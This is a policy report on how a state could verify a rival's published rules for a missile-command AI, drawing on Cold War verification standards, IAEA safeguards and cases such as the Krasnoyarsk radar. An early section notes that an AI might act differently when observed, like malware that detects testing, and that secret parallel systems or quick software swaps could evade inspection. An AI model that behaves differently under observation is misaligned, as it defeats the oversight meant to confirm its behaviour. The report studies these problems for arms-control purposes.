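# Adequate and effective verification of military AI commitments

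## What it means to verify a disclosed military AI

In arms control, verification is the process by which one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for much of the Cold War about how good that judgement had to be before either could safely accept limits on its nuclear forces. American officials used two terms for this standard, "adequate" verification and "effective" verification.

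Artificial intelligence has revived the argument over verification. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, reports that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Nonproliferation Treaty have affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. These are promises about how a military makes decisions, which satellite images cannot show.

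Suppose a country, State A, goes beyond a general promise and publishes the rules by which an AI commands its missile forces. The central rule is that the AI fires only after a confirmed attack. In this section, "disclosed decision procedure" means the published material, whether written rules, computer code or a trained model.

State B, a rival, now has to decide whether to take its own missiles off high alert. Standing down lowers the risk that a false alarm leads it to launch by mistake, but staying on alert preserves its ability to launch before incoming warheads destroy its forces. Standing down leaves both countries safer if State A has told the truth, but if State A's AI is set to strike first, it could lead State B to lose the forces it relies on to deter an attack.

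### Why disclosure alone proves nothing

State B can read and test the published code, and might even prove mathematically that the code never orders a launch without confirmation. Computer scientists also call this kind of check "verification", so Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes the two meanings and then uses the word only in its arms control sense. Even a flawless proof would apply only to the published program, and the computers in State A's bunkers may be running a different one.

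State A could publish one program and install another. It could also install the published program, let inspectors look at it, and alter the code the following week, which is why Mittelsteadt treats an initial inspection and continued compliance as separate problems. Or it could run the published program at every declared site while a second, secret system also holds authority over the missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates confirming that declared models produced the outputs claimed for them from finding undeclared uses of AI. That paper is about very large systems, with thousands of chips running for months. A missile-command program might need far less hardware, which would make a second system easier to hide.

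Even if the right program is running, it may act differently when someone is watching. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

State A would publish the same reassuring document whether or not it was honest, so the document does little to help State B judge State A's honesty. It does give State B a fixed text to check against, which has some value. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads did not provide even that. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, points out that the treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Each side declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's.

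The closest historical precedent is a promise about what was stored in missile computers. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of their strategic missiles by 30 May (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). Three of the four American missile types would hold no target data, while the older Minuteman III, whose computer needed a constant reference point, would be aimed at open ocean. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that either country could put the targets back in seconds to minutes.

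The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge* (1997) sets out both sides of the debate over detargeting. Critics said that nobody could verify the pledge and that it had no practical military significance. Defenders valued its symbolism and argued that a missile launched by accident would at least miss its old target. Both sides could be right, because little was at stake. Each country could restore its targets as fast as the other could, so it risked almost nothing by taking the other's word. State B would risk much more by accepting a military AI commitment on trust.

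State B therefore wants a deployment proof, meaning any evidence, offered to a rival, that the disclosed decision procedure is the one actually running. A sealed monitoring device could supply this proof, as could an inspector's reading of a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the code, and it changes if the code changes. The value of such evidence depends on distinctions that are easy to miss.

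### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting data on what the other side has and does, and verification means judging from that data whether the other side complies. For example, State B monitors State A when its satellites record activity at State A's command bunkers. State B's leaders then verify compliance when they conclude from the pictures that State A is keeping its word.

Woolf divides the process into five parts. Treaty language defines what counts as compliance, monitoring systems gather data, analysts refine it, political leaders evaluate it, and the state then decides how to respond if it finds a violation. She describes the evaluation as essentially political because some ambiguity nearly always remains after the analysis. No third party ruled on compliance under the US–Soviet treaties. Each side decided for itself whether its data showed compliance, and the two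 sides discussed doubts in joint bodies that the treaties created, as the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR 2019) explains. State B would also have to judge compliance for itself.

Much of the monitoring came from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors operating from outside the other country's territory. Negotiators designed treaties around what those sensors could detect. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the SALT agreements of the 1970s counted missile launchers instead of warheads because satellites could in theory spot launchers, whereas counting warheads required on-site inspections that Moscow refused. A commitment about software, by contrast, covers something those sensors miss. According to Mittelsteadt, AI runs without any obvious visible marker. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control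 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many ideal technical tools are not yet feasible but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. Inspections require an agreement, though, and agreements are scarce. New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

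### Detecting a breach and deterring one

A monitoring device can detect a breach, such as State A swapping its launch program, or deter one by making State A afraid to try. Mittelsteadt argues that even an imperfect check can reduce harm, because a state that isn't certain it can cheat undetected may hold back. Woolf adds that concealment can also discourage cheating, since it costs money and can leave the state less confident that its hidden weapons will work. This second argument looks weaker for software, because hiding a missile means building somewhere to hide it, while hiding an alternative program may take no more than a storage drive.

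Weak monitoring does damage beyond the violations it misses. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that it deters and stops less cheating, and that it gives even a reluctant state a reason to cheat before its rival does. This argument assumes that both sides can tell the monitoring is weak, which seems fair where experts study every clause.

Detection also deters nobody if violations have no consequences. Woolf reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected Washington to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it found them, because it lacked either the military means or the political will. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, considers the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that states generally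 rely on reciprocity because no outside authority can force compliance. In the example, the main threat State A faces if it is caught violating the agreement is that State B will go back on alert or do something worse.

### Detection probability and credence in compliance

State B needs enough confidence that the other state is complying before it stands down. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, said the chief value of its inspections was to provide evidence that a country was keeping its obligations, and that deterrence was secondary.

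Detection probability is the chance that a check finds an existing violation. Credence in compliance is the probability State B assigns, after seeing the evidence, to the claim that State A has complied. An inspection that would catch a swapped program nine times in ten has a detection probability of 90 percent. A clean result does not make State B 90 percent sure of compliance, because its credence also depends on how likely it thought a swap was before the inspection.

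In the nuclear case, the verification that the United States sought depended heavily on whether it expected Moscow to cheat. During the 1970s and 1980s, many Americans assumed that Moscow would cheat if it could. Analysts devised elaborate ways it might do so, and negotiators sought monitoring provisions that would expose them. In 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures, since neither side had an interest in evading it. Woolf recounts both episodes. The change came from a new American estimate of Russian motives and had little to do with sensors. Similarly, State B will want far stronger evidence if it distrusts State A than if it does not.

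A third number, the false alarm rate, is the chance that a check flags a compliant party as a violator. A device that raised the alarm after every routine software update would catch many swaps, but State B would soon either stop believing it or go back on alert for no reason.

### The two standards

In this report, "adequate" and "effective" describe how well monitoring guards against militarily significant violations, meaning breaches large enough to change the military balance or the outcome of a conflict. Monitoring is adequate if timely detection is likely enough to deter such a violation. It is effective if it catches any such violation in time to deny the violator its benefit. This second definition follows the wording of the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze.

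Suppose State A is considering a surprise attack, and a sealed device in its command centre would report a swapped program within a minute, but only half the time. State A might well decide that an even chance of losing the surprise is too much, and leave the program alone. The device would then meet the adequate standard but fail the effective one, because a State A willing to gamble would get away with the swap half the time. A device that reported every swap a week late would fail both standards, at least against an attack that came the next morning. As Woolf points out, no treaty is "100% verifiable", so in practice even the effective standard has to mean a very high probability of detection, not certainty.

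Officials used "adequate" and "effective" much more loosely. In Woolf's account, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. That is close to what "effective" means here. The Reagan administration then announced "effective verification" as a tougher test that also covered lesser violations calling for a political response, but the two standards sounded much alike in testimony to the Senate. The Heritage Foundation took "effective" to mean an emphasis on on-site inspection. Anyone reading the old documents has to check which meaning the speaker intended.

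### What a standard has to fix

A verification standard, whether called "adequate" or "effective", means little until it specifies how large a breach matters, how soon monitoring must find it, and how sure the finding must be. The IAEA has gone furthest in putting numbers on these. Under INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for inspections under the Nonproliferation Treaty, its inspections aim at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The agreement did not define these key terms. An advisory group spent several years on the problem and in 1977 proposed figures for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability, according to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The last two both concern how sure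 a finding must be, since inspectors can miss a real diversion or report one that did not happen. The group offered its figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

The current IAEA safeguards glossary sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms and gives an estimate of about 7 to 10 days for a state to turn plutonium metal into weapon components. It also describes a performance target, which is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" but expected to rise with the agency's ability to detect diversion.

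Cochran thought several of the figures were wrong. He cites an earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. He was also puzzled that the agency's goal for detecting the diversion of unirradiated plutonium was one month when conversion might take little more than a week. He added that even a month was too short for diplomacy to stop a bomb. Such precise criticism was possible because the agency had set specific numbers.

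A breach involving State A's AI can't be measured in a physical unit like the kilogram. A one-line edit that loosens the definition of a "confirmed attack" could turn a retaliatory force into a first-strike force, while a rewrite of the entire record-keeping module might change nothing that State B cares about. The size of a breach therefore has to be measured by its effect on when State A launches missiles and how many it launches. Detecting a breach in time is even harder. The IAEA could work on a timescale of days and months because metalworking is slow, but the detargeting pledge could be reversed in seconds to minutes, and a software swap could be about as quick.

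Official texts offer little guidance on how certain a verification finding must be. The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on the "degree" to which the components of an arms control agreement can be verified. None of the human-control pledges quoted in the Arms Control Association's 2026 survey gives a confidence level, and the survey found no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on implementing or enforcing human control. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 have no verification mechanism. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding Bessent described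 in November will work.

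## How American officials defined adequate and effective verification

From the early 1970s to 1992, American officials had to tell the Senate whether they could catch the Soviet Union cheating on each arms control treaty. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on long-range missile launchers in 1972 and 1979, though the Senate never ratified the second treaty, SALT II. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces. Officials defended the SALT agreements as "adequately" verifiable and the two later treaties as "effectively" verifiable. Their definitions are probably the closest thing to an official answer on how sure one rival must be that another is complying.

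### "Adequate" verification in the SALT years

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, according to *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the physicist Allan Krass in a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At first, "adequate" largely described what American sensors could already do. According to a declassified document from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, experience from the late 1960s was the main reason for judging the 1972 and 1974 measures adequate.

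Congress chose between the two words in 1977, when it amended the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House suggested "effective" verification, but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it thought the word less ambiguous. People still argued about the word long afterward. The agency had listed four things that decide whether verification is adequate: how hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the victim could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. By that list, a symbolic treaty between friendly states needs very little verification, while State B would need a great deal because it is deciding whether to take its missiles off alert in response to a hostile rival publishing its launch software.

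The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations all used much the same definition. A treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 1979 that he thought SALT II met this standard because the Soviet Union faced a "double bind". He argued that cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily, and so not worth the political risk, while the United States would detect any militarily significant cheating in time to respond.

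This argument works only if the largest breach that could stay hidden is smaller than the smallest breach that would matter. If Moscow could hide 100 missiles, the argument holds if it would take 500 to shift the balance, but fails if 50 would be enough. Much of the later debate was about one or the other of these two thresholds, though few people put it that way.

Brown also graded how confident the United States could be. In *The START Proposal*, a Congressional Research Service paper, Lowenthal (1982) explains that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute ability that nobody had. They spoke instead of levels of confidence that verification was adequate, and Lowenthal cites Brown's testimony for a scale of five: high, high moderate, moderate, low and very low. With such a scale, an official can admit that some limits are harder to check than others. But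 Lowenthal gives no percentages, so a senator who heard "high confidence" could not tell whether that meant 80 percent or 99. The labels also don't distinguish the probability of detecting a violation from how likely an official thinks it is that the other side is complying.

Adequate verification also required less than the full capability of American intelligence. In early 1979 the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that had helped it follow Soviet missile tests. In April, The New York Times reported that Brown expected to need about a year to regain the ability to verify a new treaty "adequately", and until 1983 or 1984 to recover fully. He did not think a one-year gap would be decisive, partly because the Russians would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty. By this reasoning, a gap in monitoring is tolerable if cheating takes longer than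 the gap. This offers State B little reassurance, because swapping software may take minutes or less.

One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and suggested that Mrs Brown would be suspicious if her husband came home and said he had been "adequately faithful" to her. Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". Krass thought the senator had confused a standard for behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. The treaty required full compliance, and only the ability to check compliance had to be adequate.

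### A definition built on deterrence

In June 1979, during the Carter-Brezhnev summit in Vienna, a group of Ohio academics staged a mock Senate hearing on SALT II. Two of the witnesses were Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy at Ohio State University, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate in political science. In their paper, *SALT II* (Mershon Center, 1979), they called verification adequate when it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". Neither spoke for the government, but their definition is clearer than the government's about what monitoring is supposed to achieve.

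Brown's definition requires the United States to detect any significant cheating, while Milburn and Watman's requires only a chance of detection high enough to deter the Soviet Union, which might be well short of certainty. Their definition therefore makes the monitoring side guess how its rival weighs risk. Milburn and Watman thought this guess was safe. They cited American scholars, from moderates to the right wing, who had found that Soviet leaders took risks cautiously. They also pointed to what Moscow stood to lose, including trade, technical aid and the treaty itself.

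American officials also required little evidence before acting on a suspicion. They needed only enough to feel uneasy and ask the Soviet Union a question, not proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Soviet answer would then become evidence too. This low standard makes timely discovery easier, but it presumably also leads to more false alarms.

To show that SALT II met their standard, Milburn and Watman worked out the odds of hiding a new weapon. A new missile goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they rated the American ability to spot each of these, except research, as fair to excellent. Suppose, pessimistically, that the United States had only an even chance at each of the other four. The programme escapes only if the United States misses it every time:

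0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

That is about a 6 percent chance of escaping detection at every stage, and a 94 percent chance of being detected at some stage. Milburn and Watman believed the real odds of detection at each stage were much better than even. They added that a major weapons programme takes at least ten years, so a timely warning was very likely.

The multiplication is correct only if the four stages are independent, meaning that missing the programme at one stage doesn't make the United States more likely to miss it at the next. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (Humphrey, 1980) gives good reason to doubt this. Humphrey, a Republican senator who opposed SALT II, wrote that Soviet spies had compromised the KH-11 photographic satellite and the Rhyolite signals-interception satellite, both of which Milburn and Watman had relied on. If Moscow knew what the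 KH-11 could see, it could hide the programme from the satellite during both production and deployment. Humphrey also complained that officials had withheld evidence of possible violations from people in government who needed it, in six cases for more than two months. Withholding evidence in this way would weaken detection at every stage.

Geography can have the same effect. The Heritage Foundation reported that American intelligence missed a large Soviet radar in Siberia for about 18 months because it did not know to look for one. Concentrating on known test sites makes sense when satellites are scarce, but a programme that starts elsewhere may go undetected.

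How much difference could this make? Suppose there is an even chance that American monitoring is in good shape and an even chance that the Soviet Union has found a way around most of it. In the good case, the United States detects the programme 90 percent of the time at each stage, and in the bad case only 10 percent of the time. The average at each stage is still 50 percent, exactly as Milburn and Watman assumed. But the chance of escape is now:

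½ × (0.1)⁴ + ½ × (0.9)⁴ ≈ 0.33

So the programme escapes about one time in three instead of one time in sixteen. Better sensors do not fully solve the problem. If there is a 10 percent chance that a single deception defeats all four stages, the chance of escape is at least 10 percent, however good the monitoring is otherwise.

Milburn and Watman partly answered this by pointing out that American sensors included cameras, infrared detectors, radars and radio receivers, each with different weaknesses, and that attempts at concealment often left traces of their own. That makes a complete failure less likely, but it doesn't help if all the sensors work and the same few officials withhold the results.

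The 6 percent figure also depends on treating discovery during deployment as equally useful as discovery during development. If deployment is too late for a response, only three chances to detect the weapon in time remain, and the escape probability doubles to 12.5 percent. The calculation covers only new types of weapon. A country that secretly builds more of a missile it already has can skip development and testing, which leaves two stages and a 25 percent chance of escape. Milburn and Watman conceded that the Soviet Union might manage to deploy about 100 extra intercontinental missiles this way.

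A military AI may involve even fewer stages. State A could write and test an alternative launch program indoors, on ordinary computers, and a rival might have a chance to observe it only when someone installs it. A single check would have to work about 94 percent of the time to match the result that Milburn and Watman got from four checks that each worked half the time.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

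The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" in the 1980s. Woolf explains that its officials thought the United States might be harmed politically if the Soviet Union appeared to violate treaties at will, even where the violations did no military harm. Krass's SIPRI chapter quotes two principles set out by Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. First, negotiators would decide which limits mattered strategically and then design ways to check them, rather than limiting only what satellites could see. Second, verification would have to catch real threats in time and make "ambiguous situations" less likely.

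The part about catching real threats in time repeats the old standard, but the concern about ambiguity was new. Reagan's officials suggested reducing ambiguity by signing simpler treaties or demanding more Soviet cooperation with monitoring. Krass pointed out that a rule against ambiguous treaties would exclude a chemical weapons ban and a complete ban on nuclear tests, both of which he considered vital.

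The Reagan administration's definition had become less strict by the time it had its own treaty to defend. In December 1987, a week after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the negotiator Paul Nitze told the National Press Club what the President meant by effective verification. Nitze said the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and to detect such violations in time to respond. He added that this ability would also deter the Soviet Union from cheating. The speech is included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file of papers on the treaty.

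Nitze gave a fuller definition at the Senate hearings on the treaty. By his definition, if the other side broke the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would find out early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (Senate report, quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

Brown's definition already covered militarily significant violations, timely detection and an effective response. Nitze added only what the response should accomplish. His version omits the lesser violations, which had been the administration's main reason for changing the word. Woolf records that Nitze told the senators he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence", and "high" was the top grade on Brown's scale.

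Nitze's view was closer to Brown's than to Milburn and Watman's. He mentioned deterrence as a useful by-product of verification, while Milburn and Watman made it the whole test. If Soviet leaders were willing to cheat for a 6 percent chance of escaping detection, verification failed Milburn and Watman's standard, even though the United States would probably catch the programme. It would still meet Nitze's standard as long as the United States caught the programme early enough.

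Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might be able to hide an INF missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against this, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access in America. He argued that a few hidden missiles would not be a militarily significant force, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train crews to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing.

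Senators soon argued over the Soviet Union's declaration of 650 SS-20s, its main INF missile, which carried three warheads each. According to a newspaper report in the same CIA file, the CIA and the State Department now estimated about 700, the Defense Intelligence Agency between 1,000 and 1,200, and a draft of the joint intelligence estimate 950. If the draft was right, Moscow had left out 300 missiles, enough to carry 900 warheads. Senator Jesse Helms accused Moscow of hiding between 165 and 300. Administration officials replied that the CIA's lower estimate supported the Soviet figure. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, also repeated Nitze's argument that missiles nobody could test would quickly lose their military value.

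This was a reasonable answer for missiles, which must be flight-tested before anyone relies on them, but it would be a poor one for software. State A could test a hidden launch program thousands of times in simulation without producing a signal that a satellite could detect. If State B could not find the program itself, it would have no other chance to notice the preparations.

In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition at the START hearings and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". Conservatives had long wanted something similar. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) had called for safeguards against "incremental violations" that could alter the military balance.

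Baker wanted verification to detect patterns of violations, which is much easier than detecting every small breach. If monitoring has only a 10 percent chance of noticing a minor violation and the other side repeats it 20 times, the chance of noticing at least one is about 88 percent, assuming the chances are independent. One small breach might be an accident or a misreading of the treaty, but a series looks more like a policy, and may add up to something significant before anyone treats it that way.

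Milburn and Watman thought the Soviet Union could hide 100 missiles, and the definitions treat that risk differently. Brown, Nitze, and Milburn and Watman could all accept it, as long as 100 missiles would not change the balance. Rostow would probably have objected, since a few unexplained missiles are the kind of ambiguity he wanted to prevent. Under Baker's standard, the United States might miss the first 100 but should notice if Moscow kept adding more.

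These definitions depend on what counts as militarily significant, which officials did not always try to measure. According to Hafemeister, who worked on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff at the time, the Senate attached a condition to START in 1992 that required the President to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance under five nuclear treaties and agreements. The resulting report, delivered in March 1993, spent 11 pages on violations and 1.3 on the overall assessment. It assessed the INF Treaty in one sentence, which said that on balance the treaty had strengthened Western security. Hafemeister had helped to frame the request and was clearly annoyed by the reply, but it is hard to disagree that it was thin. A method already existed, since the committee's own report on START had used a model of a nuclear exchange to work out how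 many forces would survive with and without violations.

### The case against "adequate"

Some critics of "adequate" verification asked for the impossible. Conservatives liked to repeat one analyst's "theorem" that "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". As Krass pointed out, this is true by definition. It would be just as true if the Soviet Union had hidden nothing. No monitoring system could satisfy someone who reasoned this way, because they would take finding nothing as confirmation of their suspicion.

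One of the critics' better arguments concerned time. In their definition, officials promised detection in time to respond, but Humphrey argued that the record did not bear this out. The Soviet Union reportedly first flew its SS-19 missile in early 1973, but American intelligence could not estimate its size confidently enough to raise a question until early 1975. By his count, three compliance questions had taken seven, three and two and a half years to resolve after the first detection, and early detection is not much use if the government takes that long to agree on what it saw.

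Humphrey had a similar complaint about precision. SALT II limited increases in the volume of new missiles to 5 percent, but he cited reports that American estimates of existing missiles' volume were uncertain by about 10 percent. If so, a Soviet missile could exceed the limit and still fall within the measurement error, and an official's honest report that nobody had detected a violation would be weak evidence of compliance.

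The Heritage Foundation attacked the claim that monitoring deterred cheating. It listed five assumptions behind what it called the relaxed standards of the SALT years: that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations, that violating such an important treaty would be irrational, that any secret advantage would be insignificant, that being able to monitor an activity was much the same as being able to detect cheating, and that a joint US–Soviet commission would settle complaints. It considered all five false and cited the Siberian radar and a new Soviet missile as its main evidence. These cases suggest that monitoring didn't deter all cheating, but they can't show how much more there would have been without it.

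Other critics worried that if the United States let minor breaches pass, Moscow might expect it to let major ones pass too. On this view, even a violation with no military value could be worth catching.

Lowenthal raised perhaps the most serious objection, which doesn't depend on any view of Soviet character. Brown's double bind relied on both arsenals being so large that any cheating small enough to hide would barely change the total. As treaties cut the arsenals, the same cheating matters more. A hundred hidden missiles would have been about 4 percent of the 2,250 missiles and bombers that SALT II allowed each side, but about 12 percent of the 850 missiles in Reagan's 1982 proposal. So a standard that was good enough for SALT might not be good enough for a treaty with lower limits, even with the same sensors and the same rival.

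### Krass's reply

Krass thought the argument over "adequate" and "effective" was really about whether a small lead in nuclear weapons is worth anything. SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book, describes arguments about verification as very often "surrogates for more fundamental disagreements about military doctrine".

One side believed that nuclear weapons exist mainly to deter other nuclear weapons. On this view, if each country can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, a few hundred extra missiles gain neither side anything. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance came close to this view in a closed hearing in 1977, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He said that each side had far more destructive power than it could rationally need for deterrence. Someone who believes this can tolerate a good deal of undetected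 cheating.

Others, including Nitze, at least in 1979, thought that a country with more weapons could use its lead to intimidate a country with fewer. Nitze told the Senate that if nothing matters beyond a "minimum deterrent", then none of SALT II's limits are strategically significant, since the Soviet Union could gain superiority and still leave America with its minimum. This is a good point, because it is awkward to argue both that a limit is worth negotiating and that breaking it by a modest amount would make no difference.

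Krass observed that people who saw no value in a small lead were usually content with "adequate" verification, while those who did see value in one tended to want a stricter standard. This second group often denied that a violation's military significance had anything to do with whether the United States should be able to detect it.

The SALT II debate offers some support for this, because better satellites would not have won the votes of two senators. According to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, a 1979 press report, Senator Barry Goldwater came to accept that the treaty was adequately verifiable but still planned to vote against it. Senator Sam Nunn made his support depend on higher defence spending.

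Nitze's change of position also fits, up to a point. He attacked SALT II in 1979, and eight years later he defended the INF Treaty with a verification standard much like Brown's. By one Senate staff estimate, the INF Treaty removed nearly four times as many Soviet warheads from service as American ones, which would appeal to anyone concerned with relative numbers. But the treaty also completely banned the missiles it covered and allowed inspections, so Nitze had reasons to consider it easier to verify, regardless of his views on doctrine.

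Krass's explanation is incomplete. He described a tendency and did not count votes or survey anyone. Although Vance talked about excess destructive power, he also insisted on rough parity and on never being open to nuclear coercion. Humphrey complained that a 10 percent error is too large to check a 5 percent limit, and whether that is true does not depend on one's views about nuclear strategy.

Agreeing on a doctrine would not have resolved the politics either. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which its designers called adequately verifiable if monitoring could catch secret production equal to 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That rate, 1 percent of the stockpile a year, was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown, who had defended "adequate" verification before the Senate, warned that a president who accepted such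 a margin would probably end up on the front page of the New York Times.

Krass still preferred a standard based on military significance. He argued that trying to catch every breach would produce more false alarms and ambiguous cases than any treaty could survive. He wrote of the switch from "adequate" to "effective" that "changing the word does not change the problem".

State B would face the same problem, because the harm a secret change to State A's launch rules could do depends on what State B's forces could survive. If State B has submarines that could retaliate after any surprise attack, a hidden first-strike program would be frightening but would not destroy its deterrent, so State B might accept fairly weak proof that State A is running the published program. If State B relies on the land-based missiles it is about to take off alert, a single undetected change could be decisive.

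## What the treaty record shows about detection and deterrence

American definitions of verification relied partly on a prediction that the risk of discovery would discourage Soviet cheating. The treaty record allows a rough check on this prediction. It includes two violations discovered almost by luck, and one that Soviet leaders apparently committed while expecting the Americans to notice.

### Iklé's question

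Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought people worried too much about detecting violations and too little about responding to them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he argued that a state tempted to cheat compares its likely gain with the victim's likely response. Good monitoring won't deter a state that expects the victim to do nothing. Suppose State A swaps a launch program, and State B has a 90 percent chance of detecting the swap but only a 10 percent chance of responding if it does. State A then faces a 9 percent chance of a response.

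Iklé considered four kinds of reaction to a detected violation: world opinion, political measures by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without a treaty, and measures that go further and punish the violator. Roberts (2001) reviews his reasoning in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short", and that sanctions would be hard to sustain. If the injured country only restores the old balance, a cheater who is caught is no worse off than if there had never been a treaty, while one who escapes detection gains an advantage. Iklé described this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only punishment makes the cheater risk a loss, but it also requires the victim to pay for more weapons and may speed up the arms race.

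He doubted that democracies would often do this. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) describes an episode from 1936 that shows why. An Italian heavy cruiser put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar after an accidental explosion. The British measured it and found it at least 10 percent over the 10,000-ton limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Despite this strong evidence, officials discussed a protest and then dropped it, because Britain was trying to improve relations with Italy and bring it into a new naval treaty.

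### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might also help guide interceptors. These radars took about five to seven years to build and were too big to hide, so an illegal one ought to give years of warning of a nationwide defence.

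*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes the radar that broke this rule. The Soviet Union reportedly decided in 1979 to build it near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Although one of its two main buildings eventually stood about 270 feet tall, American intelligence did not find it until July 1983, a year or more after work probably began.

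Former Soviet officials say that the legal site, at Norilsk in the far north, was on permafrost and would have cost too much. They say the government expected the Americans to spot the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical violation. Such direct evidence of a violator's thinking is rare, but it still needs some caution, because retired officials may prefer a story about saving money to one about preparing a missile defence.

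Americans disagreed about how much the radar mattered. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main purpose was early warning. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, call its military significance questionable because it was unsuited to managing a missile defence battle, but Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for that. The Reagan administration told Congress that the radar and other activities suggested that Moscow "may be preparing" a nationwide defence. The accusation was also useful to the administration. It became public shortly after Reagan announced his own missile defence programme, which was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty.

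The United States demanded for six years that Moscow tear the radar down, but it did little else. When a television interviewer asked Secretary of State George Shultz what the United States was doing about Krasnoyarsk, he answered, in a reply Ranger quotes, "We tell them that this is a violation." Koch and colleagues found no American response designed specifically for this violation. In March 1987 Reagan told Congress that compliance with past commitments was "an essential prerequisite" for new agreements, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty.

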